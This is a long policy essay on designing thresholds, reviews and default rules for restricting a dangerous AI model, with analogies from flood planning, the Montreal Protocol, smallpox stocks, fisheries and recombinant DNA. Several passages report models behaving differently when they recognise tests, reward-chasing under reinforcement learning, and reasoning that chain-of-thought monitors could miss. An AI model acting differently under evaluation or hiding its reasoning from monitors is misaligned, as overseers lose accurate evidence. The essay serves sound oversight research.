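Suppose evaluators test the held model every quarter on replicas of well-defended networks. If it can break into such networks, the owner and the regulator will cut the number of users from 100 to 10. Here, a model is "dangerous" if it has that ability and "harmless" otherwise. Before the test, the parties put the chance that the model is dangerous at 2 percent. The test gives a positive result for 90 percent of dangerous models, a figure known as its sensitivity. It also gives a positive result for 10 percent of harmless models, perhaps because a replica contains a mistake that no real network would have.

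Imagine 1,000 models in this position. Twenty are dangerous, and the test flags 18 of them. The other 980 are harmless, and it flags 98. Of the 116 flagged models, 18 are dangerous, so one positive result raises the chance of danger from 2 percent to about 16. In symbols, with *p* for the prior chance, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the rate of false positives:

*P*(dangerous | positive) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

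Odds make repeated tests easier to follow. A 2 percent chance is odds of 1 to 49, and each positive result multiplies the odds by *s*/*f*, here 9. One positive raises the odds to 9 to 49, or about 16 percent, and a second independent positive raises them to 81 to 49, or about 62 percent. A negative result multiplies the odds by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), here one ninth, so a positive followed by an independent negative returns the chance to 2 percent.

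If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, they should act when the chance of danger exceeds 1/21, just under 5 percent. One positive result is therefore enough, even though about five in six are false alarms. This conclusion depends on the entry for accepted risk. If a miss were only five times as bad, the threshold would be 1/6, about 17 percent, and one positive result would not quite reach it.

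A second test is still worth having. Among the same 1,000 models, restricting after one positive produces 98 false alarms and 2 misses, while restricting only after two positives produces about 10 false alarms and 4 misses. If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss and a miss as 20, the total loss is 138 under the first rule and about 86 under the second. The parties can get most of the benefit of both rules by restricting the model at the first positive, retesting at once, and lifting the restriction if the second result is negative. Most false alarms then last a few weeks.

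All this assumes that the two tests err independently. If a flawed replica caused the first false positive and evaluators reuse it, the second result adds almost no information. Suppose a harmless model that has failed the first test has a 50 percent chance of failing the second, while a dangerous one still has a 90 percent chance. A model that fails both tests then has about a 25 percent chance of being dangerous, rather than 62 percent. The retest should use different replicas, and preferably a different team.

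The way a model behaves under test can cause the same error in several tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although one would expect models to behave better when they recognise a test. The results depended heavily on what the model thought the test was about. It succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts where it correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, but in only 22.8 percent of those where it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. A second test that invites the same wrong guess will repeat the first test's error. The study's tests matched the real cases only approximately, and six models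 is a small sample.

False alarms also accumulate over time. If the model is harmless and each quarterly test has a 10 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false alarm over three years is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 percent. The parties should say this publicly at the start, since an unexplained series of false alarms reduces trust in the arrangement. If every alarm needs independent confirmation before a restriction becomes lasting, the chance that a false alarm leads to a lasting restriction in those three years drops to about 11 percent.

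### Leaving enough time to act

A threshold set at the point of danger comes too late if the response takes months. Suppose the owner keeps releasing new versions of the held model to its users, and evaluators record the share of well-defended replicas each version can break into. The parties judge that a foreign intelligence service would make a major effort to steal the model once that share reached 50 percent. The owner wants to move the model to a more secure data centre before then, and the move takes four months. Evaluators test every three months and need another month to confirm a result.

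In the worst case, the score crosses the threshold the day after a test. Three months pass before the next one, then one month for confirmation and four for the move, eight in all. Let *D* be the dangerous level, *g* the fastest plausible rise per month, and *L* the total delay. The threshold *T* should be no higher than

*T* = *D* − *gL*

If the score rises by at most 3 points a month, the threshold is 50 − 3 × 8, or 26 percent. If the score might double every four months, it could double twice during the eight-month delay, so the threshold has to be 12.5 percent. Monthly testing would shorten the delay to six months and allow higher thresholds, of 32 percent and about 18 percent respectively. The parties should also subtract a margin for measurement error.

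The growth rate is the easiest of these numbers to get badly wrong. The Bank of England's forecasters expected unemployment to take about three years to reach 7 percent, but it took well under one. A party that sets a threshold from its central forecast will be late about half the time, so *g* should come from the fast end of the plausible range.

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency published in 2012 to protect London from flooding, works backwards in the same way. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the height of storm surges, river flow, the condition of the defences and how often the Thames Barrier closes. For each big decision, planners estimate when the existing defences will stop being good enough, then subtract the time it takes to design, approve and build their replacement. This gives them a deadline for the decision. If the sea rises faster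 than they assumed, the deadline comes sooner.

The original plan called for a decision around 2050 on the Barrier's future and for new defences by 2070. When the agency updated the plan in 2023, it moved the decision to 2040 but kept the 2070 completion date, leaving about 30 years for the work. It also brought forward the raising of river walls upstream of the Barrier by 15 years, to 2050. Higher walls let the Barrier close less often, which gives engineers more time to maintain it.

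The indicators still need interpreting. In the winter of 2013 to 2014 the Barrier closed 50 times, far more than in any earlier season, but 41 of those closures were to relieve river flooding after heavy rain. From the total alone, the agency might have seen an alarming sign of rising seas. It could tell the difference because it recorded the reason for each closure and tracked river flow separately.

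Planners on the Thames have one advantage over AI regulators, which is that the sea rises by millimetres a year and tide gauges record it. A new AI model can have an ability that its predecessor lacked, and then testing the finished model gives no lead time. The owner then has to have the protections ready before training ends, or the parties have to tie the threshold to something earlier, such as the start of a large training run.

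### Separate levels for tightening and loosening

Suppose that crossing 26 percent also cuts the number of organisations using the held model from 100 to ten. The model's true score settles at exactly 26, and each test has a typical error (standard deviation) of 3 points. About half the results will be above the threshold and half below, so the restriction will change at about every second test. Ninety organisations could lose the model in March, get it back in June and lose it again in the autumn, although the model itself hasn't changed.

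A thermostat avoids the same trouble by turning the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. The parties could tighten the restriction at 26 percent and loosen it only when the score falls below 16. The score might fall that far as hospitals improve their defences and evaluators update the replicas to match. If a model's true score were 26, the restriction would be loosened by accident only if a test result were more than 10 points too low, which would happen about once in 2,000 tests.

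A gap between the thresholds for imposing and lifting restrictions means that two models with the same score can be treated differently. If both score 20, one may stay restricted because it once scored 27 while the other stays unrestricted because it never did, and the owner of the first will reasonably complain. A gap a few times the size of the measurement error is enough to stop restrictions from switching on and off. A wider gap needs a separate justification, for example that restoring access is slow or that a mistaken loosening is hard to reverse.

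### Perplexity as a shared limit

Most of these problems came up together in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a common indicator for the industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token (a word or part of a word) as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Researchers usually quote its logarithm, called the loss. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text.

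OpenAI published loss figures for its models going back years. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began answering long-standing mathematical questions one after another. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He wants developers to agree on a limit and stay short of it until they pass a definite milestone in overseeing their models, such as finding a better method than today's monitoring of written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

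Pachocki's proposal has the structure of an if-then commitment, but it lacks important parts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. A developer that reached the limit could therefore dispute whether it had met the conditions for continuing.

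Nobody knows which loss corresponds to which danger, either. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the scale. Without a known dangerous level *D*, the parties can't work back from it to a threshold. They can still use a perplexity limit as a point at which to stop and examine the system, but the chosen number will be partly arbitrary.

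Mint's *Explained* reproduces several weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about. No model can predict text perfectly, so perplexity also has a floor, whose level is unknown. As models approach it, smaller improvements will correspond to larger leaps in ability. Equal drops in perplexity would then not mean equal increases in danger.

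The most serious weakness of perplexity is that it leaves out everything a model gains after pretraining. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already warned of a similar problem in new AI laws, which largely assumed that progress came from larger pretraining runs just as companies were turning to other methods. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered OpenAI on 4 December by publishing his company's figures. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) welcomes OpenAI's disclosure and values loss as a research tool, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal index.

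| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the stronger o3 through. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet likewise had almost the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140. Limits on computing power have a related problem. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so they would have fallen below the reporting threshold in the Biden administration's 2023 order.

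A limit can also change what developers do. Kaplan fears that a cap on pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Developers could also invent better training methods while the limit is in force and jump ahead when it lifts. And they could game the measure itself. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text worse than other models of the same ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still think a perplexity limit would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing development. They find it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

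Checking is difficult because companies split text into different tokens and test on different material, so their figures are not normally comparable. Microsoft got round this by testing its MAI-2 Base model, with OpenAI's permission, on OpenAI's evaluation text, split into the same tokens. According to thezvi, the result was 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring uncertainty per byte of text instead, which would not depend on how the text is split, and using different test material.

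The case for perplexity is also stronger than its critics usually allow. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. Monitors that read the written reasoning would miss more of what such models do. If that relationship holds, perplexity tracks the monitoring problem that Pachocki wants solved before developers go further, even though it tracks overall ability poorly.

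Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability scores taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and resident outside auditors. That seems right, but the parties have to decide how to combine them. Suppose the held model's regulator tracks three independent indicators, each with 90 percent sensitivity and a 10 percent false positive rate. If any one indicator can trigger an alarm, the parties will almost never miss a danger but will have a 27 percent chance of a false alarm every quarter. If all three must agree, false alarms almost disappear, but the parties will miss 27 percent of real dangers. With the 2 percent prior, an alarm under the "any one" rule means only about a 7 percent chance of danger, which is enough to justify calling the parties together within days but weak grounds for automatically cutting off 90 organisations.

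## Setting reviews, decision makers and defaults

The owner and the regulator of the held model need to know whether a measure takes effect automatically when an indicator crosses its threshold, or whether they must meet and decide. If they are to meet, they also have to settle in advance who will weigh the evidence, how many votes a change needs, and what happens if no proposal gets enough votes.

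### Automatic measures and reviews

An automatic measure is fast, and nobody can lobby against it when it is triggered, but the parties have to write it before they know the circumstances. The European vaccine contracts tied to the WHO's phase 6 had this weakness. The Bank of England kept its freedom to judge because it had promised only to review interest rates at its threshold. But a review also lets a party that dislikes the evidence keep asking for more.

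Whether a response should be automatic or wait for a review depends on how much harm a delay would do and how easily the parties could undo a mistake. If a hospital's login details appear for sale, the owner should cut off that hospital automatically, because doing so takes a minute and so does restoring access. Moving the model to a more secure data centre takes four months and a lot of money, so the parties should meet to decide. In most cases in between, a short automatic restriction can give the parties time for a review.

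They also have to choose between reviews on fixed dates and reviews after particular events. Scheduled reviews catch slow changes that nobody would raise an alarm about, such as hospitals gradually repairing their networks, and they don't frighten anyone. However, they come too late if the rival releases an equivalent model in February and the next review is in December. Event-driven reviews solve that problem, but someone has to declare that the event has happened. If both parties must agree that the rival's model is equivalent, either can block the review by disputing it. It is safer to let each party call a review alone, perhaps twice a year at most.

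For the held model, the terms might look like this.

| Event | What the owner does that day | Review | If the review ends in deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarterly test is positive | Cuts users from 100 to 10 | Within 30 days, after a retest on different replicas | The cut stays for 60 days, then an outside panel decides |
| A user's login details appear for sale | Cuts off that user | Within a week | The user stays cut off |
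| The rival releases an equivalent model | Nothing | Within 14 days | Current restrictions stay for 60 days, then the panel decides |
| The yearly review date arrives | Nothing | Every entry in the threat assessment | As for the rival's release |

### Who assesses, who decides and by what majority

The arrangement for the held model should separate assessment from decision-making, as in the American programmes that McCray and colleagues studied. The evaluators would report how likely the model is to be dangerous and why. The owner and the regulator would then decide what to do, and could reject the evaluators' advice if they published their reasons.

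With two parties, both must agree to every change. Suppose the arrangement grows to five parties, and each has a 10 percent chance of objecting to a well-justified loosening of a restriction for reasons of its own. The change passes 59 percent of the time if the vote must be unanimous, and 92 percent of the time if four votes are enough. Now suppose the case for loosening is bad, and each party has a 20 percent chance of being persuaded by it. Unanimity lets the bad change through about 3 times in 10,000, and the four-fifths rule about 67 times. Giving up the single veto therefore lets through another third of the good changes and very few bad ones.

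That calculation assumes the parties make their mistakes independently, and they often won't. If three of the five sell AI models, a market slump will push all three in the same direction. When the parties form camps like this, requiring a majority within each camp gives better protection than requiring a larger majority overall.

### What happens when nobody agrees

Suppose the owner and the regulator meet in December. The latest test was positive, the retest was negative, and the evaluators aren't sure the replicas still resemble real hospitals. The regulator puts the chance of danger at 7 percent and the owner puts it at 4. They had agreed to keep the model restricted if the chance was above about 5 percent, so they deadlock, even though each is reasoning correctly from its own estimate. With the same evidence, who has access in January depends on the default for a deadlock. If restrictions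 continue, only the ten organisations that kept access after the positive test have the model. If restrictions lapse, anyone can buy it on New Year's Day.

When the chance of danger is close to the threshold for holding the model, the wrong default adds little to the expected loss. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as 20, then at a 7 percent chance of danger the expected loss is 1.4 from releasing the model and 0.93 from holding it. At 4 percent, the figures are 0.8 and 0.96. The default matters far more when one side deliberately causes a deadlock despite strong evidence against its position. If new tests raise the chance to 30 percent and the owner stalls until the restrictions lapse, the expected loss is 6, compared with 0.7 from holding. If the chance falls to 1 percent and the regulator stalls to keep the restrictions in place, the expected loss is 0.99, compared with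 0.2 from releasing. At worst, stalling by the owner does much more harm than stalling by the regulator.

The default also determines who has to argue for a change. If restrictions continue by default, the regulator can keep them in place by doing nothing, and the owner has a reason to pay for better tests. If they lapse by default, the owner can wait while the regulator has to make the case for keeping them, even though the owner has the model and most of the data. A release is also hard to reverse, because attackers keep whatever they learned while they had access. These are good reasons to let the held model's restrictions continue by default. However, a restriction can then outlive its purpose while the regulator does nothing, so under the rules in the table above, a long deadlock goes to an outside panel.

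Other arrangements need different defaults. Emergency measures often carry an expiry date, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran brought UN sanctions back unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Restrictions can also tighten on schedule if decision makers deadlock. Under the 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol, the use of CFCs, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, would be halved unless two-thirds of the voting parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise.

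### How the Montreal Protocol changes its own limits

The treaty's parties soon went much further than half, without negotiating a new treaty each time. Since 1989, expert panels have reported regularly on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) allows the parties to use these assessments to make an "adjustment", which changes how much of a listed chemical each country may produce or consume, and by when.

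The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties then have to exhaust every effort to reach consensus. If they still disagree, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. An adopted adjustment doesn't need ratification by any legislature and binds every party, including any that voted against it, normally six months after the official notice goes out.

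The double majority replaced a rule that required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of all consumption, which gave the United States and Europe great weight. Developing countries make up about three-quarters of the parties, so they could reach two-thirds by themselves. With the double majority, neither developed nor developing countries can impose an adjustment on the other group.

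The parties to the Montreal Protocol have adjusted it at seven meetings, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. The first two rounds turned the planned halving of CFCs in richer countries into a complete phase-out by 1996, apart from essential uses. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) gives notice that the adjustments adopted in Vienna on 7 December 1995 would bind all parties from 5 August 1996, less than eight months later.

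Adding a new chemical to the treaty is much slower because it takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties adopted four amendments between 1990 and 1999, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline* shows that the last ratifications came in 2014. When the parties wanted to restrict HFCs, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate, they talked for six years before agreeing on a path to an amendment. They adopted the amendment in 2016, and it took effect in 2019 for the countries that had ratified it. An AI arrangement could face the same delay if its parties can adjust a cap on training runs by vote but need a new agreement to cover another way of making models more capable.

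The Protocol should be copied with care because its circumstances were favourable. The evidence consistently supported tighter limits, and manufacturers kept finding substitutes. The parties have never had to force an adjustment through by a vote. The possibility of a vote may have made holdouts more willing to compromise, but nobody has seen the adjustment procedure overcome determined opposition from a major power or settle a dispute about whether the danger had shrunk.

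### The last two smallpox collections

The dispute over whether to destroy the last samples of smallpox virus has been a much harder test. Smallpox killed about 30 percent of the people who caught it, until a WHO vaccination campaign wiped it out in 1977. In a 1975 survey, 74 laboratories reported holding the virus, according to *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* by the biological weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker (2009). In 1978 an accident at the University of Birmingham infected two people and killed one. The World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states vote, then urged laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over. Since 1983 the WHO has authorised only two collections, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and one in Russia. The Russian government moved its collection from Moscow to Vector, a laboratory in Siberia, in 1994.

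Everyone expected these collections to be temporary.

| Destruction date | Who chose it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1993 | A WHO scientific committee, in 1990 | Scientists protested, and sequencing of the virus ran late |
| 1996 | A WHO expert committee, in 1994 | The Assembly picked a later date |
| 30 June 1999 | The Assembly, in 1996 | The United States decided to keep its stock, and the Assembly approved more research |
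| End of 2002 | The Assembly, in 1999 | The Assembly dropped the date in May 2002 |
| 30 June 2010 | 46 African states, with Jordan, Iran and Thailand, proposed it in 2006 | The United States, Russia and a few others blocked it |

In 1999 the United States wanted open-ended research on smallpox drugs and vaccines, because other countries might be hiding the virus. India insisted on a default under which all work with live virus would stop at the end of 2002 unless the World Health Assembly voted to extend it. The Assembly also set up an expert committee to approve every experiment.

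In the autumn of 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The letters made a biological attack seem more likely, although they contained a different germ and were no evidence of who had smallpox. On 16 November the US health secretary, Tommy Thompson, announced that the country would keep its smallpox virus until it had adequate defences. In his statement, which the State Department's International Information Programs published as *Health Secretary Announces Smallpox Preservation* (2001), he cited the events of the previous two months. According to KFF Health News' *Reversing Policy, U.S. Will Not Destroy Smallpox Stock*, the conditions for destroying the virus included at least two licensed antiviral drugs and a vaccine that everybody could take.

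The same events could instead support destruction. One argument for destruction was that a scientist with access could smuggle a sample out, and the FBI later blamed the letters on a researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Henderson and Fenner, two veterans of the eradication programme, had argued in *Recent Events and Observations Pertaining to Smallpox Virus Destruction in 2002* (2001), just before the letters came to light, that the case for destruction was stronger than a year earlier.

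Tucker and Okutani, in *Global Governance of “Contentious” Science*, report that by May 2002 many countries that had wanted the virus destroyed had accepted more research. China agreed on condition that the work finish as soon as possible and that a later Assembly set a new date for destruction, according to CBS News' *Smallpox Stocks To Survive, For Now*. Some extension was likely even without the letters, because President Clinton had decided in 1999 to keep the American stock, and in December 2001 the expert committee found that significant parts of the research would not be finished in time. The attacks probably explain why the Assembly set no date at all.

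This reversed India's default. The World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised "further, temporary, retention" and put off setting a new destruction date until the research allowed consensus on one. From then on, the virus would be kept if the Assembly deadlocked, and the two countries that held it could cause a deadlock at any time. CIDRAP's *Expert says US should agree to destroy smallpox virus stocks* reported Tucker's 2011 warning of "a diplomatic train wreck" unless Washington accepted a firm deadline. That May, the Assembly argued for two days and postponed the decision for three years, although the United States had wanted five. It took up the question again in 2016, 2019 and 2024.

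The restriction of smallpox virus to two laboratories has largely held. A 2007 resolution requires the WHO to inspect both every two years and publish the reports, after removing sensitive details. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists eight visits to Atlanta and seven to Vector since 2009. The WHO has not always kept to the schedule, and it did not inspect Vector between February 2019 and October 2023. Inspections also cannot account for every sample. In 2008 Vector announced that it had thrown out 200 samples with no outside witness. In 2014 staff at another American facility found 16 forgotten vials, six of which held live virus, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019).

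The inspections continued after the United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026. Three months later, the country let a WHO team inspect the Atlanta laboratory for a week. WHO (2026) found nothing that needed immediate correction and asked for a plan to address smaller issues. The Assembly has endorsed keeping the virus, and its next review is due in 2029 or sooner.

The deadlines had some effect on the research. The expert committee turned down a broad programme of drug development because it would have run past 2002, and told scientists to concentrate on drugs they had already identified. But the virus was not destroyed by any of the deadlines, and the conditions that replaced them did not lead to its destruction either. By 2021 American regulators had approved a safer vaccine and two drugs that attack the virus in different ways, which together roughly met the conditions set in 2001.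 By then the case for keeping the virus also rested on mpox, a related disease, and on advances that might let someone build smallpox from published gene sequences. In 2004 James LeDuc of the CDC told Tucker and Okutani that the science would be completed eventually, but that he doubted politics would ever allow destruction.

Each deadline reopened the dispute between the same two camps. Yet the countries without the virus got something in return for most of their concessions. The 1999 extension came with the expert committee, and the 2007 compromise came with the inspections every two years. Tucker and Okutani think the Assembly would not have let the two countries keep their stocks if the committee had not approved the research, so both countries had a reason to cooperate. The disputes did little harm to safety, because the freezers stayed locked and the inspectors kept coming whether or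 not the Assembly agreed on a date. If the storage rules had expired with each deadline, the same disputes would have been dangerous.

The expert committee was weak because it could only advise. In 2002 it recommended destroying some hybrids of smallpox and animal viruses that no longer had any scientific value. American officials refused, calling destruction a "slippery slope" toward losing the rest. A WHO official conceded that the organisation could not enforce the recommendation.

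### Catch limits set by formula

Fisheries regulators face a similar contest every year, when scientists advise a catch limit and ministers have to defend it to fishing communities. Griffin Carpenter and colleagues compared the limits that European Union ministers set between 2001 and 2015 with the scientific advice. Ministers exceeded the advice in about seven cases out of ten, and by 20 percent on average.

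Some regulators have therefore agreed on a harvest control rule, a formula that turns an estimate of the fish stock into a catch limit. In its usual form, the fishing rate stays at a target while the spawning stock *B* is above a safe level *B*ₛ, and falls in proportion below it:

fishing rate = target rate × min(1, *B*/*B*ₛ)

If the stock drops to half the safe level, the fishing rate halves too, and nobody has to propose it.

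Norway and Russia, which share the cod of the Barents Sea, have set quotas both with and without such a rule. The political scientist Geir Hønneland has traced their negotiations. Scientists advised a catch of 110,000 tonnes for 2000, but the two countries' joint commission set the quota at 390,000. It allowed 395,000 tonnes for each of the next three years, although the advice never rose above 305,000. The commission agreed on a harvest control rule in 2002 and first used it for the 2004 quota. From 2005 to 2012, the quota was within about 11 percent of the advice in every year but one.

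The exception was 2007, when scientists advised 309,000 tonnes, partly because boats were landing a great deal of unreported fish. The rule normally limited changes to 10 percent a year, and the commission cut the quota by that much, from 471,000 tonnes to 424,000. A limit on yearly changes protects crews from sudden losses, but it can prevent a full response to bad news.

The comparison overstates how much the rule helped. Scientists now often calculated their advice from the commission's own formula, so some of the agreement was automatic. The cod stock was also growing, which makes advice easier to follow. Even so, under the rule, two governments with an obvious interest in larger quotas accepted cuts they had previously refused.

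The commission that manages southern bluefin tuna handles surprises more carefully. In 2011 it adopted a formula that resets the catch limit every three years, by at most 3,000 tonnes. Its scientists had first tested the formula on many simulated stocks. Every year they check for "exceptional circumstances", meaning evidence outside the range of those simulations, such as very few young fish or large unreported catches. A minister's dislike of the limit is not grounds for reopening it. If the scientists find exceptional circumstances, the formula stays in force while they judge how serious the problem is. Only then do they advise the commission to change the limit or review the formula.

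The held model's parties could write a similar clause for their automatic cut to ten users. They might list two circumstances that cast doubt on the test: a flawed replica and signs that the model recognised it was being tested. The evaluators would decide whether either had occurred, and the cut would stay in place while they investigated.

### Who may revise the thresholds in AI law

Two of the main AI laws set thresholds for computing power, and both provide for changing them. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls under extra duties for models with "systemic risk", unless its developer can show that it doesn't belong in that category. The European Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary, and it can do so without a new law. The amendment takes effect unless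 the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, which either can extend to six. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

The default therefore favours revision, because a new number becomes law unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission's power to revise lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them opposes it. But the Commission has no deadline for proposing a new number.

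California's SB 53 has the opposite arrangement. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. A stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold by regulation.

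The department's first report, due by 1 January 2027, should start with the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 53's definition of a frontier model. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold, according to Kaplan's figures. If those figures count all the training that SB 53 counts, most of a leading developer's new models fall outside the definition and will remain so until legislators change the threshold.

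## Loosening restrictions in steps

Suppose that by autumn most of the hospitals using the held model have repaired the flaws it found, and the owner has built better filters against misuse. The evaluators lower their estimate of the chance of danger to 3 percent, below the roughly 5 percent at which the parties agreed to hold the model. The owner wants to sell it to every hospital in the country. The regulator replies that the filters have only been used with 100 carefully chosen customers. The parties could admit another 100 organisations, monitor them for three months, and then decide about the next 200.

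The estimate of 3 percent may be wrong, and a small step tests it with little risk. Each step needs a relaxation condition, an observation period before the next step, and a way to reverse it that the parties agree on beforehand. For the held model, the steps might look like this.

| Step | Relaxation condition | Observation period | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 100 to 200 organisations, all defending hospitals or power networks | Outside testers spend 500 hours on the filters without getting past them | 3 months | One confirmed misuse suspends the newcomers that day, with a review within 14 days |
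| From 200 to 400, including small software firms | The owner can trace any misuse to a user within a day | 3 months | The same |
| General release with filters | An open challenge runs for a month and nobody finds a reliable way past the filters | 6 months | The owner can switch off the riskiest functions for everybody within the hour |

The conditions for loosening a restriction should match the reasons for imposing it. If the parties restricted the model because its filters were weak, stronger filters are grounds for loosening the restriction, but the owner's falling sales are not.

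The table excludes publishing the model's weights because anyone could copy them and remove the filters, and the owner could never get them back. Other steps are also harder to reverse than they look. For instance, a hospital that has let its security staff go will resist losing the model that replaced them. Contracts should therefore warn every new user that access may end without notice.

### What a clean record is worth

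The owner will probably offer the absence of incidents as its main evidence. Suppose every user has the same chance *p* of causing a serious incident in any month, independently of the others. The chance of no incident in *n* user-months is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

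The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*.

If 100 organisations use the model for three months without an incident, that gives 300 clean user-months and an upper bound on the incident rate of 1 percent per user per month. At that rate, 100 organisations would cause about one incident a month, and the owner would have been lucky to see none in three months. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean user-months, or two and a half years with 100 organisations. Lowering it to one in 10,000 takes 25 years.

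Even this calculation is too optimistic. If the owner's monitoring catches only half of all incidents, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The users also aren't independent, since one published trick could defeat the filters at every hospital on the same day.

The result also applies only to the model and the users that produced it. A stronger model may do things that its predecessor could not, and the first 100 users were the ones the owner trusted most. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes what happened when more people were allowed to test one set of filters. Paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a model give harmful answers to ten test questions. They often succeeded on some questions, but none succeeded on all ten. When an open challenge let anyone try, several people found ways past every question within five days.

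The rule of three also helps in choosing the size of a step. Suppose *N* users have had *t* clean months, so the upper bound is 3/(*Nt*). The parties then multiply the number of users by *k* and watch for another *t* months. If the true rate is at the bound, the expected number of incidents in that time is

3/(*Nt*) × *kNt* = 3*k*

Doubling the number of users therefore risks about six incidents before the next review, whether it starts from 100 users or from 10,000. Multiplying it by ten risks about 30. Being able to reverse the increase should reduce both figures, because the first incident would probably come within weeks. But with three-month observation periods, growing from 100 users to at least 10,000 takes 21 months in seven doublings, compared with six months in two tenfold steps.

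The parties might accept the risk of six incidents if each meant a short outage at a clinic. But if one incident could close a region's hospitals for days, no realistic period without incidents would be long enough to justify the next step, and they would need other evidence. Deliberate attempts to break the filters are more informative than months of ordinary use, because most hospital staff never try to misuse the model. This is why the requirements in the table include outside testing and an open challenge.

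### Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1982

Biologists loosened a set of restrictions in steps half a century ago. By 1973 they could join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria, usually a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* called K-12. The technique had not harmed anyone, but bacteria carrying genes from something such as a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and settle in people's intestines. Researchers at a conference that summer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risk.

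The Academy's panel, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, reported in July 1974. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists its three recommendations: that scientists postpone certain experiments; that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, set up a committee to write guidelines; and that experts meet internationally to discuss the risks. The postponement was voluntary and covered the experiments that worried the panel most, such as giving bacteria new toxin genes or the DNA of animal viruses.

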